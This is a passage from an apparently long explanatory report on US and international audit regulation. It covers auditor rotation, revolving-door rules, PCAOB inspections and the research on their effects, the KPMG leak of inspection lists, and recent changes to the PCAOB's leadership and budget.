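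Adams may return as lead partner in year 11, when Cole has to leave, and the two could take turns for the rest of their careers without breaking the rule. If Adams had stepped down early, he could not have become the concurring partner right away. According to guidance reproduced by PwC, a PCAOB standard normally requires a wait of two audits, so that he does not review an audit he has just been running.

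The limit would not have removed Andersen's lead partner from Enron in time. David Duncan took over the audit in 1997, so the limit would have let him stay through 2001, the year Enron collapsed.

### Auditors who take jobs with the client

An auditor who hopes to become a client's finance chief has a reason not to upset its managers. If he gets the job, he will know how his former colleagues test the accounts, and they may be reluctant to challenge him.

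Section 206 of the Act imposes a cooling-off period. An audit firm may not audit an issuer if the issuer's chief executive, chief financial officer, chief accounting officer, controller or equivalent worked for the firm and took part in the issuer's audit in any capacity during the year before the current audit began. The SEC extended the rule to anyone who oversees financial reporting, including directors. It exempted staff who spent ten hours or less on the audit, unless they were the lead or concurring partner.

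The wait can last much longer than a year, because the firm must complete a full annual audit after the one the person last worked on. In the SEC's example, a company files its annual reports on 15 March 2003, 5 April 2004 and 10 March 2005. An auditor who last works on the account on 24 March 2003 has already begun a new audit period, so she cannot become finance chief until 11 March 2005. If she stops on 15 March 2003 instead, she can start on 6 April 2004.

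If she takes the job too soon, the company has to find another auditor, which gives it a strong reason to wait. The rule does not cover junior finance posts or friendships that outlast the waiting period. An earlier body, the Independence Standards Board, considered a compulsory wait in 2000 but chose to let firms manage the risk themselves, with extra caution during the first year.

### What partner rotation changed in China

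*Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) uses unusual Chinese data on audit adjustments, the changes an auditor requires to a company's figures before they are published.

ACCA's *Quality audit* (2018) reports that auditors made adjustments in 77 per cent of cases in a partner's final year before compulsory rotation and 75 per cent in a new partner's first year, compared with 66 per cent in years unaffected by rotation. Nearly twice as many adjustments lowered profit as raised it, and those that lowered it cut it by 16.2 per cent on average.

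The increase in the first year fits the idea that a new partner takes a fresh look, while the increase in the final year suggests that departing partners tidy up their files before a colleague reads them.

Money may be another reason. With ten years of extra pay at stake, the lead partner in the worked example was better off refusing only if the chance of exposure was above 61 per cent. That threshold would fall to 38 per cent if he had five years left with the client, and to 9 per cent if he had one, which is close to his colleagues' 6.4 per cent.

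These results may not apply elsewhere. Zhang told ACCA that personal relationships, or guanxi, matter a great deal in China and that long relationships may encourage collusion. *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality* (Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu, 2014) studied 273 Chinese companies and found that audits improved for three years after a rotation, but not in places with more developed legal systems or where a few large audit firms dominated the market. The United States looks more like those places, because it has a developed legal system and a few large firms dominate its audit market.

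### What it changed in the United States

American companies did not have to name their audit partners until 2017, so earlier researchers had to identify them in other ways. *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans, 2017) used public letters between companies and the SEC, some of which were copied to the partner by name.

After a rotation, companies discovered and announced more restatements, but misstatements were no more or less common. A new partner may therefore find a predecessor's old errors but miss as many new ones. Companies also increased their valuation allowances for deferred tax, which reduce the recorded value of tax benefits they may never use. Since optimistic managers prefer a small allowance, the increase suggests that new partners accepted fewer optimistic forecasts.

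*Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States* is less encouraging. It used compulsory partner rotations collected by hand from SEC filings and found no material improvement in audit quality. The only statistically significant result, which the paper describes as limited, was that accounts might be more likely to contain a material error after a rotation, particularly when the audit firm was also fairly new to the company.

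The largest study, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017), used confidential PCAOB records to examine 17,903 annual audits of 3,333 companies by six large firms from 2008 to 2014. The lead partner changed 3,852 times in this sample. The study's measures of audit quality included accruals, restatements and the faults that PCAOB inspectors found.

On average, audit quality did not fall over a partner's five years or improve when a new partner arrived. However, companies announced more restatements in the first two years after a rotation, as Laurion and colleagues had also found. The sample was large enough to detect a yearly change in accruals as small as 0.07 per cent of a company's assets, so the researchers could rule out all but very small effects on accruals. The published version, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and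 Tenure* (2021), reached the same main conclusions.

In a new partner's first year after a rotation, the audit took more hours but the fee fell, and both changes reversed over the next few years. The audit firm therefore bore much of the cost of the new partner's learning at first and recovered it later. First-year fees fell only in cities where audit firms competed strongly, perhaps because clients there could more easily threaten to leave.

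Sharma, Tanyi and Litt (2017), in *Costs of mandatory periodic audit partner rotation*, found the opposite for fees, which rose after a rotation. They also found that audits took longer to finish. But they assumed that every partner stayed for the full five years. Gipper and colleagues had the actual dates and found that 38 per cent of rotations within a firm came early.

Handovers were smoother at large clients, and the records suggest that the next partner often shadowed the outgoing one before taking over. This helps explain why quality did not fall after a rotation.

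It is harder to say whether the five-year limit works. The results could mean that it achieves little, or that five years is too short for familiarity to do much damage. Every company in the sample had the same limit, so the data cannot show what would have happened if partners had stayed for fifteen years.

*Determinants and Career Consequences of Early Audit Partner Rotations*, a follow-up study of 3,973 rotations by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, found that partners were more likely to rotate off an audit early around the time of a restatement or an adverse PCAOB finding. Retirements and promotions did not explain the pattern, so firms were probably removing partners whose audits had gone wrong.

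However, their earlier paper found that unexplained departures were also more common when the auditor had reported weak internal controls at a company that later restated its accounts. In those cases the partner had correctly warned investors, and the client may have wanted a different partner. An audit committee should therefore ask why a partner is leaving early and whether management requested it.

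### Changing the whole firm

Partner rotation does not change the audit firm's stake in the client. In the worked example, the firm still has $63.9 million to lose when one partner replaces another. If the firm had to give up the client after one more year, it would have only about $9.5 million at stake, and refusing misleading accounts would be more profitable than accepting them whenever the chance of exposure was above 1 per cent. The new firm would also be a competitor with no reason to protect the old firm's reputation. But a firm near the end of its term might hope to sell the client consulting once the audit is over.

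Congress considered firm rotation after Enron but, following heavy lobbying by accountants, required only individual auditors to rotate, according to Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011). Section 207 of the Act ordered a study of firm rotation instead. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported in November 2003 that firm rotation "may not be the most efficient way" to improve audits (quoted in *Audit rotation misinformation*). The GAO cited the cost and the loss of the auditor's knowledge of the company.

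The GAO estimated that rotation could raise audit costs by more than 20 per cent in the first year, according to an AICPA letter that the accounting firm Armanino cites. The GAO relied heavily on surveys of audit firms and the companies they audited. Both groups knew the subject well, but they would also have borne the costs, and very few American companies had ever rotated firms as a matter of policy.

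The PCAOB revived the idea in August 2011. Its chairman, James Doty, said inspectors were still finding auditors who deferred to clients, including some who had allowed a company to backdate major contracts. The board asked for comments on limiting how long a firm could audit the same company, perhaps to ten years or more.

Most of the several hundred replies opposed it. Richard Hatfield, an accounting professor at the University of Alabama, told Treasury & Risk that firm rotation would add little to partner rotation. According to Armanino, opponents also cited research suggesting that audits were up to three times worse in the first two years after a change of auditor. But companies that change auditors voluntarily are often in trouble already, so such figures are weak evidence of what would happen if changes were made on a fixed schedule.

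In 2012 Congress exempted newly listed "emerging growth companies" from any future rotation rule. In July 2013 the House voted 321 to 62 to bar the PCAOB from requiring any company to rotate audit firms. The Senate did not pass the bill, but Doty said in early 2014 that the board was no longer working on the idea. Since 2017 the PCAOB has instead required each audit opinion to state when the firm began auditing the company.

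The European Union went further. Under a 2014 regulation that took effect in 2016, a listed company, bank or insurer must normally change its audit firm after ten years, and the old firm may not return for four. Member states may allow 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly. Lead partners must also leave the audit after seven years and stay off it for three.

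Italy has required firm rotation since 1975, longer than any other country. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) uses data on working hours obtained from Italian audit firms. New auditors charged 16 per cent less than normal in their first year although they worked 17 per cent more hours, and they later raised their fees by more than the original discount. Reported earnings were of lower quality in the first three years of an auditor's term than in later ones. South Korea required firm rotation from 2006 but abandoned it after a few years. Gipper and colleagues note that Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2010) found both discounts and start-up costs there.

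American companies that changed audit firms voluntarily had similar experiences. Gipper and colleagues studied 431 such changes and found that the new auditors charged lower fees and worked much longer hours at first. The new auditors were more likely to report weak internal controls, which their predecessors may have missed, but PCAOB inspectors were also more likely to find fault with their work.

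Firm rotation also does little if the company still chooses a lenient replacement. Gujarat's three-year limit on audit firms did not stop false pollution readings. Where only four firms can audit a large multinational, some of the possible replacements may already sell it services that an auditor is not allowed to provide.

### Rotation in name only

A short break can leave the relationship intact. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* studies partners who returned to former clients in China, which required only two years away. Judging by how often they qualified their opinions, these partners were more lenient towards their former clients. The American five-year break for lead partners makes this less likely, but other partners have only a two-year break, the same as in China.

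A successor can also be too close to the person leaving, and section 203 does not prevent this. In the ten-year calendar, Cole works under Adams for two years before replacing him. Adams may have trained Cole, supported his promotion and explained why the firm accepted each disputed figure. Cole then starts with useful knowledge but may be reluctant to reopen those decisions, especially if Adams is now his superior.

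Researchers do not seem to have measured how such successors behave, but the PCAOB data offer some indirect evidence. When the lead partner changed together with the concurring partner or a senior manager, companies were more likely to announce restatements and auditors were more likely to report weak controls. This suggests that replacing more of the team brings a fresher look at the company, but audit firms may also replace whole teams because they already suspect a problem.

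An audit committee can check whether a rotation has brought a fresh review, which it has not if the new partner has merely copied his predecessor's reasoning into this year's file. The committee can ask where the new partner worked before, who proposed him, and which of last year's most difficult judgements he has tested again from the original evidence. It can also ask for a partner from another office.

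## Inspecting the auditors' work

A new audit partner can reopen an old judgement, but he works for the firm that made it. The audit committee, which can question him, seldom sees his working papers. Whoever sets up an audit therefore has to decide whether someone outside the firm will check the auditors' work, and who will pay for the checking.

### When audit firms reviewed one another

Until 2002 American audit firms checked each other. In the 1970s the Penn Central railroad went bankrupt, and Senate hearings revealed that some companies had bribed foreign officials and hidden the payments from their auditors. When a Senate subcommittee considered regulating accountants in 1977, the AICPA set up its own scheme as an alternative to legislation. Each member firm had to undergo a peer review every three years, in which another firm examined its procedures and a sample of its audits. A five-member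 Public Oversight Board supervised the scheme. By 2001 the scheme covered about 1,200 firms, which audited some 17,000 companies, according to the board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002).

John Burton, a former chief accountant of the SEC, warned Congress in 1978 that people would probably see peer review as "a process of mutual back scratching". Charles Bowsher, the board's last chairman, repeated the warning to the Senate in March 2002 and said events had proved it right. He still believed the early reviews had led firms to make real improvements.

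The Public Oversight Board depended on dues from the firms it oversaw. In December 1999 the SEC asked it to check whether audit firms were obeying the independence rules, and a few weeks later the SEC reported thousands of breaches at PricewaterhouseCoopers. In May 2000 the AICPA section that collected the dues refused to pay for the reviews, and the work stopped. Melvin Laird, the board's longest-serving member, called this "the worst incident in my 17 years". The five largest firms then agreed to more limited reviews, but by January 2002 they had still not handed over documents that the board had requested the previous July.

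Peer reviewers also left out some of the audits most worth examining. In November 2001 Deloitte & Touche was finishing its peer review of Andersen when Enron announced its restatement. Deloitte extended the review to Andersen's Houston office and to the firm's guidance on special-purpose entities. It did not examine the Enron audits, because the peer-review program normally excluded any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit. Deloitte gave Andersen an unmodified report, the peer-review equivalent of a clean opinion. The Public Oversight Board agreed with the result after its staff spent about 700 hours supervising the review.

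That report covered Andersen's system of quality control and gave no assurance about any single audit. Reviewers sometimes found fault. In the same year, Ernst & Young gave a modified report to McGladrey & Pullen, a smaller firm, although the faulty audits were not of SEC-registered companies.

The scheme had little power to investigate or punish. It could not compel anyone to testify, and its investigators did not normally see the working papers of an audit that had gone wrong. Disciplinary cases waited, often for years, until lawsuits had ended. GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (2002) added that the AICPA had rejected the Panel on Audit Effectiveness's recommendation to make the oversight board the client of the peer reviews.

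In January 2002 the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, announced a plan for a new regulator. He had discussed it with the AICPA and the five largest firms but not with the oversight board, which voted to disband three days after the announcement. Bowsher (2002) told Pitt that the members felt they had no other recourse. The SEC published its detailed proposal in the Federal Register (2002) that summer and listed the board's ineffectiveness among the reasons for change.

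The departing board advised Congress to create an independent body with its own inspectors and to fund it through fees on listed companies, so that the audit firms could not withhold its funding again. Congress adopted much of this advice.

### How Congress designed the PCAOB

The SEC appoints the five full-time members of the PCAOB, a nonprofit corporation. Exactly two must be, or have been, certified public accountants, so the profession cannot hold a majority.

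A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit an issuer. The PCAOB writes the standards for those audits, which the profession used to write for itself. The PCAOB's own staff inspect the firms' work, and it can demand documents and testimony from registered firms. If it finds a violation, it can fine the firm or its partners, bar individuals from auditing issuers, or cancel the firm's registration. The SEC approves the PCAOB's rules and budget and hears appeals against the PCAOB's penalties.

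Most of the money comes from an annual fee on issuers, roughly proportional to their market value. If the fee totalled $250 million, a company with 0.2 per cent of the market's value would pay $500,000. Companies are still paying, but they cannot choose their auditor's inspector, bargain over the fee or refuse to pay. Audit firms can no longer cut off the money, as they did in 2000.

The arrangement survived a constitutional challenge in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010). Beckstead and Watts, a small Nevada audit firm that the PCAOB had criticised after an inspection, joined a campaign group in arguing that the board was too far beyond the president's control. The SEC could remove board members only for good cause, and the president could remove SEC commissioners only for good cause. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this double protection was unconstitutional. It struck out the board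 members' protection and left the rest of the Act in force, so the SEC can now dismiss board members at will. Under the second Trump administration it has replaced all but one of them, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026).

### One inspection from start to finish

The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 issuers, and otherwise at least once every three years. Only six firms currently have annual inspections, but they audit the great majority of issuers. The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* sets out the main stages. They might go like this for the audit of a manufacturer that reports $80 million of spare parts:

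1. *Choosing the audit.* Inspectors pick some audits because they look risky and others at random. The firm has no say. The inspectors choose the manufacturer because its stock has grown faster than its sales, and they decide to examine only the stock and the revenue.
2. *Reading the file.* They study the auditor's working papers on those two areas and interview the audit team. The team had relied on a computer listing of the parts but had not tested whether the listing was complete and accurate.
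3. *Writing a comment form.* The inspectors discuss the gap with the firm and look at any further papers it produces. They are not satisfied, so they set out the problem on a written form. The firm may reply in writing.
4. *Deciding whether to report it.* The firm replies that the team knew the system well from earlier years. The PCAOB considers the answer and decides that the deficiency belongs in its report.
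5. *Sending a draft.* The firm has 30 days to challenge the draft report, and the board can change it.
6. *Publishing the report.* Once the board has approved the final version, the firm has another 30 days to ask the SEC to review it. The PCAOB then posts the public part on its website.

The firm may meanwhile have to do the missing work. If it tests the listing and finds that all the parts exist, the manufacturer's accounts were right. If it finds a material error, the manufacturer may have to restate its accounts.

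The report divides the findings as follows:

| Part | Contents | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| I.A | Audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion when it signed | Everyone, but the company appears only as "Issuer A", usually with its industry |
| I.B | Other breaches of PCAOB standards or rules | Everyone |
| I.C | Apparent breaches of the independence rules, including some that the firm found itself | Everyone |
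| II | Criticisms of the firm's quality control | Only the firm and regulators, unless the firm fails to satisfy the board within 12 months |

A Part I.A deficiency does not mean that the accounts were wrong. Inspectors often cannot tell whether they were, because they see the auditor's file and the company's public statements but have no direct access to its managers or books. The checkers in Gujarat went back to the factory and measured the pollution again, whereas PCAOB inspectors mainly examine the auditor's record of its own work.

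This limits what an inspection could have achieved at Enron. Inspectors reading Andersen's files could have questioned the Raptors' hedges and Carl Bass's removal, but they probably would not have found the Chewco collateral, which Andersen had apparently missed.

Congress kept Part II secret to encourage firms to correct their faults. If a firm fixes its weaknesses to the board's satisfaction within the year, the criticism never becomes public, so the firm has a strong reason to fix them and less reason to dispute every criticism. But the secrecy disadvantages outsiders, because a company choosing an auditor in March may not know that inspectors criticised the firm's training or supervision in January. The PCAOB does let firms discuss these findings with their clients' audit committees, so a committee can ask about them and draw its own conclusion if the firm refuses to answer.

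### What a deficiency rate measures

Newspapers and politicians often quote the share of inspected audits with Part I.A deficiencies as if it applied to all of a firm's audits. It does not, because inspectors look for trouble. Imagine a firm with 1,000 audits, of which 200 are risky:

| Type of audit | Number | Deficient | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Ordinary | 800 | 40 | 5% |
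| All | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |

Suppose that 12 per cent of a firm's audits are deficient. The PCAOB inspects 60 audits, choosing 45 from a risky group and 15 at random from the whole firm. It can expect to find 18 deficient audits in the risky group and about two in the random sample. It would therefore report 20 deficient audits out of 60, or 33 per cent, when the firm's true rate is 12 per cent.

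The reported rate can also change while the quality of the audits stays the same. If, the next year, the PCAOB picked 30 audits for risk and 30 at random, it would expect to report a rate of about 26 per cent, and the firm could wrongly claim that its audits had improved.

Publishing the random picks separately would solve part of the problem, but 15 audits are too few for a reliable estimate. If the true deficiency rate were 12 per cent, a sample that size would contain no deficient audits in about one year in seven, and four or more in about one year in ten.

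In practice, the mix of inspected audits does change. At the annually inspected firms, the PCAOB chose 85 per cent of the audits it inspected on the basis of risk in 2018 and 71 per cent in 2019, according to the *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) from the Center for Audit Quality, the audit firms' industry group. The deficiency rate hardly moved, from 26 to 25 per cent. Either the firms' audits had become slightly worse, or the risky audits were not much worse than the rest. We can't tell which from the published rates, and the same problem applies to the drop to 8 per cent that the PCAOB reported for the four largest firms in August 2026.

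Choosing which audits to inspect by their risk makes more sense as a deterrent than as a measure of quality. In this example, a risky audit has about a 24 per cent chance of inspection each year and an ordinary one only 1.5 per cent. If inspectors recognise and expose misleading accounts half the time, the chance of exposure is about 12 per cent for the risky audit and below 1 per cent for the ordinary one. In the earlier worked example, refusing to approve misleading accounts was the better choice for the firm when the chance of exposure was above 6.4 per cent. Inspection alone would therefore deter the firm from approving a risky client's misleading accounts, but not an ordinary client's.

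### Evidence that inspections improve audits

The more investors trust a company's reported profit, the more its share price should react when that profit differs from analysts' forecasts. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2019) used this idea to test whether the PCAOB had made accounts more credible.

They compared 4,289 companies that had American auditors with 579 U.S.-listed companies whose foreign auditors the PCAOB had not yet inspected. Most of the Act's other requirements applied to both groups, which helps separate the effect of the PCAOB from that of the rest of the reform. They measured share prices over the three days around each company's annual earnings announcement.

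Before the inspections, an earnings surprise of 1 per cent moved the share prices of companies with American auditors by 3.7 per cent. Afterwards it moved them by about 4.4 per cent, once the researchers had allowed for changes in the foreign group. The effect was weak after the PCAOB's limited trial inspections in 2003 and clearer after the first full inspections in 2004.

A second test excluded foreign companies. The PCAOB took three years to complete its first inspections of the small American auditors, so the researchers could compare clients of auditors it had already inspected with clients of those still waiting. The sample was much smaller, at 1,338 annual observations, but price reactions again grew after the inspections.

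Gipper and colleagues also tested other explanations for the increase. It was not concentrated among Andersen's former clients, whose investors had the most reason to demand better accounts after Enron. It was even stronger among companies exempt from the new audits of internal controls, so those audits cannot explain it. The published version of the study, *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, reached the same conclusion.

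The result shows that investors found the accounts more believable, but the accounts may not have been more accurate. The study also cannot separate the effect of inspections from that of the PCAOB's new standards and penalties. Two of the three researchers had worked with the PCAOB, Gipper as a research fellow and Leuz as an economic adviser.

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, studied auditors' behaviour more directly. Some foreign governments refused to let PCAOB inspectors into their countries, so Lamoreaux could compare auditors who were open to inspection with those who were not, all of them auditing US-listed foreign companies. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in internal controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The two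 groups of auditors had not differed noticeably before the PCAOB existed, and the pattern held even in countries that already had their own audit regulator.

Governments that refuse inspectors may differ from other governments in ways that also affect audits. But long-standing national differences are less likely to explain the gap, because it did not exist earlier.

Inspections may also improve audits that inspectors do not examine. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but used auditors registered with the PCAOB. The PCAOB had no responsibility for these companies, but their audits improved after it first inspected their auditors. The most likely explanation is that the audit firms changed their general methods or training.

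The new regime may also have driven weak auditors away. DeFond and Lennox found, in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 SEC clients each left the market after the Act. Those that left were more likely than those that stayed to have avoided peer review or broken PCAOB rules, and had received worse reports from reviewers and inspectors. Their former clients' next auditors were then more likely to warn that the company might not survive.

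Fargher, Jiang and Yu disagreed in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*. They measured quality by clients' discretionary accruals and restatements, and found that the departing auditors were no worse than the small firms that replaced them. The choice of measure matters because an auditor who dislikes regulators will tend both to skip peer reviews and to leave when a new regulator arrives, even if his audits are sound. Restatements, though, miss errors that nobody discovers.

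Aobdia's *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?* compares 15 common academic measures of audit quality with confidential results from PCAOB inspections and audit firms' own internal inspections. Only three of the measures were linked to the deficiencies that both kinds of inspection found. Restatements were among the strongest predictors, which suggests that inspectors' findings have some connection with accounts that later prove wrong.

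An earlier working paper by Aobdia found that audits with a warning about the client's survival were more likely to have Part I deficiencies, perhaps because auditors feel protected once they have given a warning and do less work elsewhere. Studies by Lamoreaux and by DeFond and Lennox treated more of these warnings as a sign of better audits, so part of their evidence may reflect more cautious auditors rather than more thorough ones.

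*Insights into auditor public oversight boards*, a review of the research, concludes that most of the evidence points to better audits after inspection. The studies of foreign auditors and of investors' reactions support that conclusion best, because both compare changes over time with those in a group that inspectors had not reached.

### Do inspections reward paperwork?

In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, however, DeFond and Lennox describe the audit profession as "harshly critical" of the programme. Auditors usually complain that inspectors judge what is in the file. Inspectors may cite a deficiency when an auditor questioned management closely but wrote little down, yet accept a weak conclusion supported by a long memo. This gives partners a reason to spend time on documents for the inspector instead of on the client's hardest accounting problem.

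Firms prepare for inspections. Demetrios Logothetis, the PCAOB's current chairman, who spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, said in April 2026 that firms identify the clients inspectors are likely to choose and send "an army of people" to review the working papers (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*). Reviewers who arrive before the partner signs the opinion may catch real errors, but those who arrive afterwards can only tidy the working papers. Either way, the chosen audits may look better than the rest of the firm's work, which partly offsets the bias from picking risky ones.

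Similar behaviour occurs when audit firms inspect their own work. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, found that audit teams can often predict an internal inspection and concentrate their effort on that audit. There was some evidence that the client's accounts improved that year, so the extra effort was not all paperwork, but teams that can predict an inspection can also tell when one is unlikely.

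Critics also point out that inspections rarely uncover false accounts. The Center for Audit Quality counted 4,668 inspections of audits by the firms inspected every year from 2009 to 2022, according to NACD, an association of company directors. Inspectors found 1,451 of the audits, or 31 per cent, deficient, but only 37 inspections led to a major restatement. The Center, an industry group, concludes that inspections confirmed the auditors' opinions 99 per cent of the time.

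Inspectors examine only parts of an audit and usually cannot establish whether the accounts are right, so an inspection that ends without a restatement does not confirm the auditor's opinion.

In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) make a more careful case for judging audits by results. They argue that audits exist to identify material errors, so regulators should care most about how many errors remain in audited accounts. They found that major restatements had been fairly rare since 2007 and were becoming rarer, even though the PCAOB's chair had called a 46 per cent deficiency rate "unacceptably high". The market value lost around these restatements averaged about 0.025 per cent of total market value a year.

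The researchers also asked 17 audit committee members to choose between pairs of imaginary audit teams. A team's past accuracy influenced the choice more than its inspection record did. Good communication mattered almost as much as accuracy. That is less reassuring, because Enron's audit committee had also been comfortable with Andersen. One of the researchers holds a professorship that Ernst & Young supports and that carries the firm's name.

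Regulators answer that accurate accounts are mainly the work of management. If 3 per cent of companies have material errors in their accounts, an auditor who approves everything without doing any work will be right 97 per cent of the time. Doxey and colleagues accept that such an auditor would be unreliable but argue that the errors would show up over many audits, which is true only if someone discovers them. Anyone who had counted restatements in 2000 would have recorded Andersen's opinions on Enron as accurate.

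An inspector could rely less on paperwork by repeating some of the audit work, such as asking customers to confirm a sample of the debts they owe. This would cost more and require access to the company. Logothetis instead wants inspections to concentrate on firms' systems of quality control, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*, but peer reviewers examined Andersen's system in 2001 and passed it.

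## Keeping the inspector independent and its penalties credible

Congress made sure the PCAOB doesn't depend on the audit firms for money, but the firms can still hire its inspectors, and politicians can still replace its board and cut its budget. Inspections must also be backed by credible penalties, and since Andersen collapsed, regulators have been reluctant to punish a large firm too severely.

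### How KPMG got hold of the inspection lists

In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits, or 46 per cent, up from 34 per cent the year before. KPMG made better results a priority. It hired Brian Sweet, who had helped inspect its audits for the PCAOB, and he brought confidential documents with him. These details come from the SEC's order *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), and KPMG admitted the facts in it.

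Before Sweet left the PCAOB in April 2015, he copied its list of the KPMG audits it planned to inspect that year and its criteria for choosing them. He testified that on his second day at KPMG, David Middendorf, who ran audit quality there, told him to remember where his paycheck came from. Sweet's superiors at KPMG had the list within days.

It came too late to change much, because KPMG had already locked the working papers for all but two of the audits. But Sweet could tell partners why the PCAOB had picked their audits, which helped them prepare their answers. He also gave the selection criteria to a consultant KPMG had hired to predict inspections. Later he sent a colleague confidential comments on another firm's audit of a Spanish bank, to help KPMG win a different Spanish bank as a client.

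The 2016 list was more useful to KPMG. Cynthia Holder, a former PCAOB inspector who had followed Sweet to KPMG, was still friends with Jeffrey Wada, who worked at the PCAOB and had just missed a promotion. On 28 March he called her and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients. Auditors then had 45 days after issuing an opinion to assemble the final file, and that period had not yet ended for these audits. Sweet, Holder and others reviewed the papers for seven of the banks and suggested revisions to the audit teams. To hide the purpose, David Britt, a partner, told the teams for all 35 banks in a monitoring programme that the review was routine.

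The programme covered loan-loss allowances, which are banks' estimates of how much their borrowers will fail to repay. Inspectors had often criticised KPMG's work on the general allowance, but in 2016 they had no complaints about it and picked out two of the reviewed audits as successes worth studying. After the leak was discovered, the PCAOB inspected audits of ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in the allowance work for six.

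The PCAOB learned of the scheme from KPMG. In February 2017 Wada passed on a list of 47 audits, which Middendorf called "too good not to use". These audits were still under way, so KPMG could have changed far more. But when Sweet warned one partner about a coming inspection, the partner suspected that he had inside information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB. If she had kept quiet, the PCAOB would probably have published the 2016 results as a real improvement.

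### What the leak cost those involved

All six accountants lost or left their jobs. The SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018) quotes one of its enforcement directors calling the scheme "literally stealing the exam". The SEC barred Sweet from practising before it.

KPMG paid $50 million and had to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The penalty also covered cheating on the firm's training tests. Auditors had shared answers, and some had lowered the pass mark and passed with less than a quarter of the questions right.

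Courts later threw out the criminal convictions over the leak. A jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud in 2019, and Middendorf was sentenced to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, according to Latham & Watkins' *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec*. But wire fraud requires the taking of property, and in 2022 a federal appeals court ruled in another case that advance knowledge of a regulator's plans is not property. Prosecutors then conceded that they had not proved the inspection lists were property either, as King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader and Former KPMG* (2023) explains. By March 2024 the courts had also thrown out the convictions of the four who had pleaded guilty, including Holder, who had already served eight months, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud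 Convictions Thrown Out* (2024). The leak itself was never disproved, but the statute prosecutors used did not fit it, so a law that sets up an inspector should make it a crime to leak the inspector's plans.

KPMG now locks its files within two business days, and in 2024 the PCAOB adopted a 14-day limit for all auditors. These limits leave less time to tidy a file, but do not help if the firm learns of an inspection during the audit. Sweet moved to KPMG within weeks of leaving the PCAOB. A cooling-off period would have delayed him, but it might not have stopped Wada, who, according to the SEC, was seeking a job at KPMG when he leaked the lists.

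### New leaders and a smaller budget

In 2025 the House Financial Services Committee approved a plan to abolish the PCAOB and move its work to the SEC. Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, said in a speech that the plan deeply troubled her. Williams (2025), in *PCAOB Chair Williams Delivers Remarks at Baruch College's 23rd Annual Financial Reporting*, pointed out that the ten largest American companies were together worth $17.4 trillion, far more than Enron had been. The House passed the plan as part of President Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill", but the Senate removed it.

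Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, told senators that the SEC "won't miss a beat" if it absorbed the PCAOB. But he acknowledged that it would be $300 million short, because the PCAOB cost $400 million a year and the SEC had saved only $100 million from staff departures, according to *US SEC's Atkins acknowledges $300 million shortfall in absorbing PCAOB* (Roland, 2025).

Without a new law, the SEC used its existing powers to change the PCAOB's leadership and budget. Williams resigned in July 2025 at Atkins's request, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. In January 2026 the SEC appointed four new board members, including Logothetis as chairman, and kept only George Botic from the old board. It also cut the PCAOB's budget by 9.4 per cent to $362.1 million. Because the PCAOB had not been spending its full budget, the new figure was only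 3.7 per cent below its estimated spending for 2025, according to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the 2026 Budget*.

Atkins (2026) defended the cuts in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*. He argued that the fee that funds the PCAOB works like a tax on listed companies and that the board has great power over audit firms, so the SEC has to check both. He had voted against the board's budget in 2007 because of its high salaries. Only the SEC can hold those salaries down, since companies must pay the fee whatever its size.

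The chairman's pay fell from $672,676 to about $323,000 and the other members' from $546,891 to about $317,000. The board had suggested a 20 per cent cut, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). For a full board of five, the cuts save about $1.3 million, or 3 per cent of the total budget reduction. They will mainly affect who wants the job. Daniel Goelzer, one of the PCAOB's first board members, told Ho (2026), in *PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts*, that lower pay would put off people who came for the money but also some well-qualified people who were earning more elsewhere. He was more worried about cuts to senior staff pay, because inspections depend on experienced staff and more of them would leave.

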